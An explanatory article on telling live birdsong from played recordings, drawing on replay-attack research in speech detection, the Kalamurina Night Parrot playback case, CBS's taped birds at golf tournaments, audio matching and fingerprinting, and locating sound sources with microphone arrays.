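Neri studied what happens when a replay detector learns new places one at a time. The recordings came from a row of four microphones used outdoors, in a quiet enclosed space, in a lounge with music and television, and in a moving car. Each time the detector trained on a new place, it got worse at the earlier ones. By the end, its equal error rate (EER) on those places had risen by 18.8 percentage points, and its average EER over all four was 24%. Using a separate spatial filter for each place lowered the average only to 23%. The order of the places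 mattered more. The average was 19–21% when the lounge came last and 28–33% when the car came last.

Detecting replayed sound remains difficult even with several microphones. *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps* (2026) converts the microphones' signals into maps of where sound comes from. Its errors rose substantially in places absent from the training data, particularly for arrays with few microphones. The study used the only public collection of replay attacks with synchronised recordings from several microphones. That collection covers just four places, which is partly why *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection* (2025) proposes simulation.

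### Deepfake detectors listen for something else

Most programs that detect fake voices are built to find synthetic speech. They may not flag a recording of a robin played through a loudspeaker, because a real robin sang the song.

In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) played human and synthetic speech and re-recorded it with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. Their best detector's equal error rate rose from 4.7% on the original files to 18.2% on the re-recorded ones. Training it on speech with simulated echoes lowered the error rate to 11%, although the echoes came from the same 109 set-ups as the test, which probably helped.

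The detector accepted 98.3% of the original human recordings as genuine, and 97.7% of the same recordings after they were played through a loudspeaker. The extra errors after playback came from synthetic voices. For one speech synthesiser, the detector caught every original clip but only 59% of the replayed ones. Müller and colleagues also added ordinary noise to the originals, which had little effect, so playback probably removes or covers the small flaws the detector uses to identify synthetic speech.

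Some detectors trained on older collections called every re-recorded clip fake, including the human speech. Müller and colleagues' explanation is that the fakes in those collections had poorer sound quality than the genuine speech, so the detectors had learned to treat poor quality as a sign of fakery rather than to recognize loudspeakers. A bird detector that did the same would reject a live robin singing in the wind.

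### From voices to birds

Loudspeakers and echoes affect birdsong by the same physics as speech, so playback should leave the same kinds of traces in both. They are harder to detect in a garden, mostly because of distance. Zhang's team placed the microphone 15 to 50 centimetres from the loudspeaker, and He's team placed it 10 to 50 centimetres away. Over open ground, sound from a loudspeaker 10 metres away is 26 decibels quieter than from one at 50 centimetres. The traces are weaker than the song, so background noise hides them first.

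Distance can also make a live bird sound like a recording. The song of a robin at the far end of a garden can lose treble and gain echo on its way to the microphone, much as a recording does. A person usually speaks to a device from a typical distance and direction, but a robin may sing from a hedge, a roof or the next garden.

Existing speech programs would also discard useful sound. Neri's program removes everything above 8 kHz, which would cut off the upper part of a grasshopper sparrow's song.

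Even a good replay detector would raise many false alarms in a garden where playback is rare. Suppose a log has 1,000 robin detections in a day, and 10 of them come from a phone. If the program misjudged 3% of recordings and 3% of live birds, it would flag nearly all 10 recordings along with about 30 live robins, so only a quarter of its warnings would be right. At an error rate of 12%, only about 7% of its warnings would be right. The owner would also have to choose the threshold beforehand, whereas researchers find the EER threshold afterwards, using the correct answers.

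Measuring these error rates for birds requires recordings of live birds and of loudspeakers playing the same species, made at the same perches, with the same recorder and in similar weather. If the live songs came from Xeno-canto and the playback from a garden microphone, a network could score well by telling the microphones apart. Researchers would then have to test the network in gardens and on loudspeakers left out of its training, because speech programs do much better in conditions they were trained on.

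The playback recordings from *Bird-Call Recognition Across Distance* wouldn't be enough to show whether a machine can tell a loudspeaker from a live bird. They all come from one loudspeaker, wild birds may be calling in some of them, and there are no matching recordings of live birds.

An owner could make a small training set at home by recording a robin on its usual perch, then recording a loudspeaker playing a different robin from the same spot. The speech results suggest that a program trained on these recordings might work well in that garden with that loudspeaker, but fail in a neighbour's garden with a different one.

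### The Night Parrot calls at Kalamurina

In September 2018, an acoustic recorder at Kalamurina Wildlife Sanctuary in South Australia picked up calls of the Night Parrot, a critically endangered Australian bird. John Young, a field naturalist then employed by the sanctuary's owner, the Australian Wildlife Conservancy (AWC), led the fieldwork. After an expert on Night Parrots verified the recordings, AWC published them as evidence that the species lived there.

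Critics said the call recorded at Kalamurina was identical to a recording of a bird in Western Australia, according to *Where to now for the Night Parrot?* (2019) on the birdwatching blog Sunshine Coast Birds, which dates the Kalamurina recording to 2017. AWC asked four independent scientists to review this and other evidence. They concluded that the calls were playback of publicly available recordings of a Western Australian bird.

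Peter Menkhorst, who chaired the panel, told Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation, that Young's own field notes showed he had played those recordings near his recorders on the same night. Field workers often play calls to attract a bird, and The New Daily (2019) reports that Young had been doing so. Menkhorst said the panel couldn't tell whether the mix-up was intentional. Young disagreed with the findings and, according to the BBC's *Night parrot finding in Australia not backed up by evidence*, denies any wrongdoing. Sunshine Coast Birds reports that he told supporters he might have played the recording there but didn't remember doing so.

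The expert who verified the calls had presumably identified the species correctly, since the recording was of a real Night Parrot.

The panel found no reliable acoustic evidence of Night Parrots at Kalamurina at the time, but it didn't conclude that there were none. AWC said the remaining recorders might still provide such evidence. Menkhorst, Fitzsimons and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the strength of evidence for records of Night Parrots at Kalamurina*, also judged a feather from the sanctuary and photographs of nests in Diamantina National Park, Queensland, to be insufficient proof. AWC retracted the records and adopted stricter rules for using playback and keeping notes.

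Night Parrots seem to live at Diamantina. Sunshine Coast Birds' *Night Parrot records from Diamantina National Park* (2021) describes a 2019 report to AWC that placed them at at least three sites where Young had earlier recorded them. Withdrawing a doubtful record doesn't settle whether the bird is present.

### Taped birds at golf tournaments

In the summer of 2000, birdwatchers heard a canyon wren during a CBS television broadcast of a golf tournament in Michigan. The species never occurs east of Texas, according to The Seattle Times' *Heard those birds when golf's on TV?* (2000). White-throated sparrows then sang during tournaments in Kentucky and Ohio, where they don't belong in summer. According to WNYC Studios, the wren alerted birdwatchers to the added sound.

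YuLee Larner, a former president of the Virginia Society of Ornithology, noticed a second clue. She said the sparrows sang "the same thing over and over and over again", whereas live birds vary their songs. A CBS spokeswoman confirmed that the network had at times used taped birds. She said producers preferred local sound and put birdseed beside a microphone to get it, but they couldn't always record enough.

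CBS promised to stop using taped birdsong. Viewers listened closely to the Masters tournament in Georgia the following spring and heard cardinals, Carolina wrens, blue jays and other species that belong there at that time of year. In *Some birds aren't par for course*, de Moraes asks whether CBS had switched to live sound or chosen better tapes. Ken Hollinga of the American Birding Association told a reporter that he didn't know.

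A range filter would flag the canyon wren because it was outside its range, but it couldn't detect a tape that played only species expected at the location. Larner's clue would still work on such a tape if the recording repeated.

### Matching exact copies

A listener can easily mistake two similar songs for the same recording, particularly if the bird has only one song. A program can compare the sound waves themselves. It lines up two clips, multiplies each measurement in one by the corresponding measurement in the other, and adds up the products. Dividing by the overall strength of the clips removes differences in volume:

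match = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

Here x and y are the measurements in the two clips. The result is 1 for exact copies and near 0 for unrelated sounds. Three measurements per clip are enough to show the method:

| Clip | Measurements | Match with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1, 3 | 1.00 |
| Copy at half volume | 1, −0.5, 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Quiet copy with noise | 1.2, −0.3, 1.4 | 0.99 |
| A different song | 3, 2, −1 | 0.07 |

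The copied song can begin anywhere in a clip, so the program slides one clip along the other and keeps the highest value.

Echoes and an uneven loudspeaker can change the wave enough to spoil this comparison. Audio fingerprinting, the technique behind many music-recognition apps, is less affected because it uses only the brightest points, or peaks, of the spectrogram. It stores hundreds of pairs of peaks, and one entry might record that a peak at 4,200 Hz came 310 milliseconds before one at 3,600 Hz. If a second clip contains many of the same pairs in the same order and the same spacing, it is very probably a copy. A live robin may repeat a phrase, but it is unlikely to reproduce every interval that closely.

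An owner could use either method to compare new clips with a library of known recordings, such as the Xeno-canto files for that species. This could catch a visitor playing a popular robin recording on a phone. It could also work in a case like Kalamurina, where the played recordings were public. The date of each recording matters, because a match could also mean that somebody uploaded a recording of the garden's own robin.

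A program can look for played recordings by comparing the log's clips with one another, without a library of known recordings. The 30 chiffchaff calls in Captain Bodgit's test file would match each other closely, and clips of his swift caller would probably match once its recording repeated. The program has to ignore matches between overlapping windows.

Neither comparison catches a fresh recording. If someone records the local robin this morning and plays the song once this afternoon, no library has it and the log contains no earlier playback. The log may contain the original song, but this helps only if the detector's microphone was close enough for the two versions to share recognisable detail. A long recording without repeats also goes undetected until it starts again. So although a match is strong evidence of copying, finding no match is only weak evidence that the bird is live.

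### Locating or seeing the source

Several microphones can show where a song came from, whether or not anyone has heard the recording before. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so if a song reaches one microphone 10 milliseconds before another, its source is about 3.4 metres closer to the first. The possible positions of the source form a curve across the garden. A third microphone gives a second curve, and the source normally lies where the two cross. A fourth microphone is needed to find its height as well.

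The microphones' clocks must agree closely, because a 10-millisecond error shifts the calculated difference in distance by 3.4 metres. Separate network streams can easily drift apart by more than 10 milliseconds. Because BirdNET merges its channels, another program has to do the calculation from the original recordings.

If every swift call comes from the nest box on the north wall, the owner can check there for a loudspeaker. A fixed location doesn't prove playback, because a live robin may return to the same perch all morning. Calls from many species at a single point are more suspicious, although a lyrebird could mimic those too.

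Wild birds often sing in places where this method works badly. *Unattended field measurement of bird source level* (2024) used a microphone array to measure how loudly wild birds call. Very many of the recorded calls were unusable because the birds were too far away or too low relative to the microphones, although the study still obtained results for six species. According to the paper, seeing the birds would have helped to identify more of the calls, especially short ones.

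A person who sees a robin open and close its bill in time with the song has better evidence that the bird is singing than any of these programs can give. A camera can record the same evidence if it is close enough and its sound and picture are synchronized. An observer who doesn't check the bill could mistake a recording from a hidden loudspeaker for the song of a silent robin sitting beside it.

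Failing to see a bird proves much less, because leaves and darkness hide many singing birds. Photographs can also be inconclusive. According to Sunshine Coast Birds, a camera trap at Kalamurina photographed a possible Night Parrot in 2016, and the bird's presence there remained in dispute. A loudspeaker is often easier to find than a bird. An owner who traces a song to one bush can look there and ask the neighbours whether anyone was playing birdsong at that hour.
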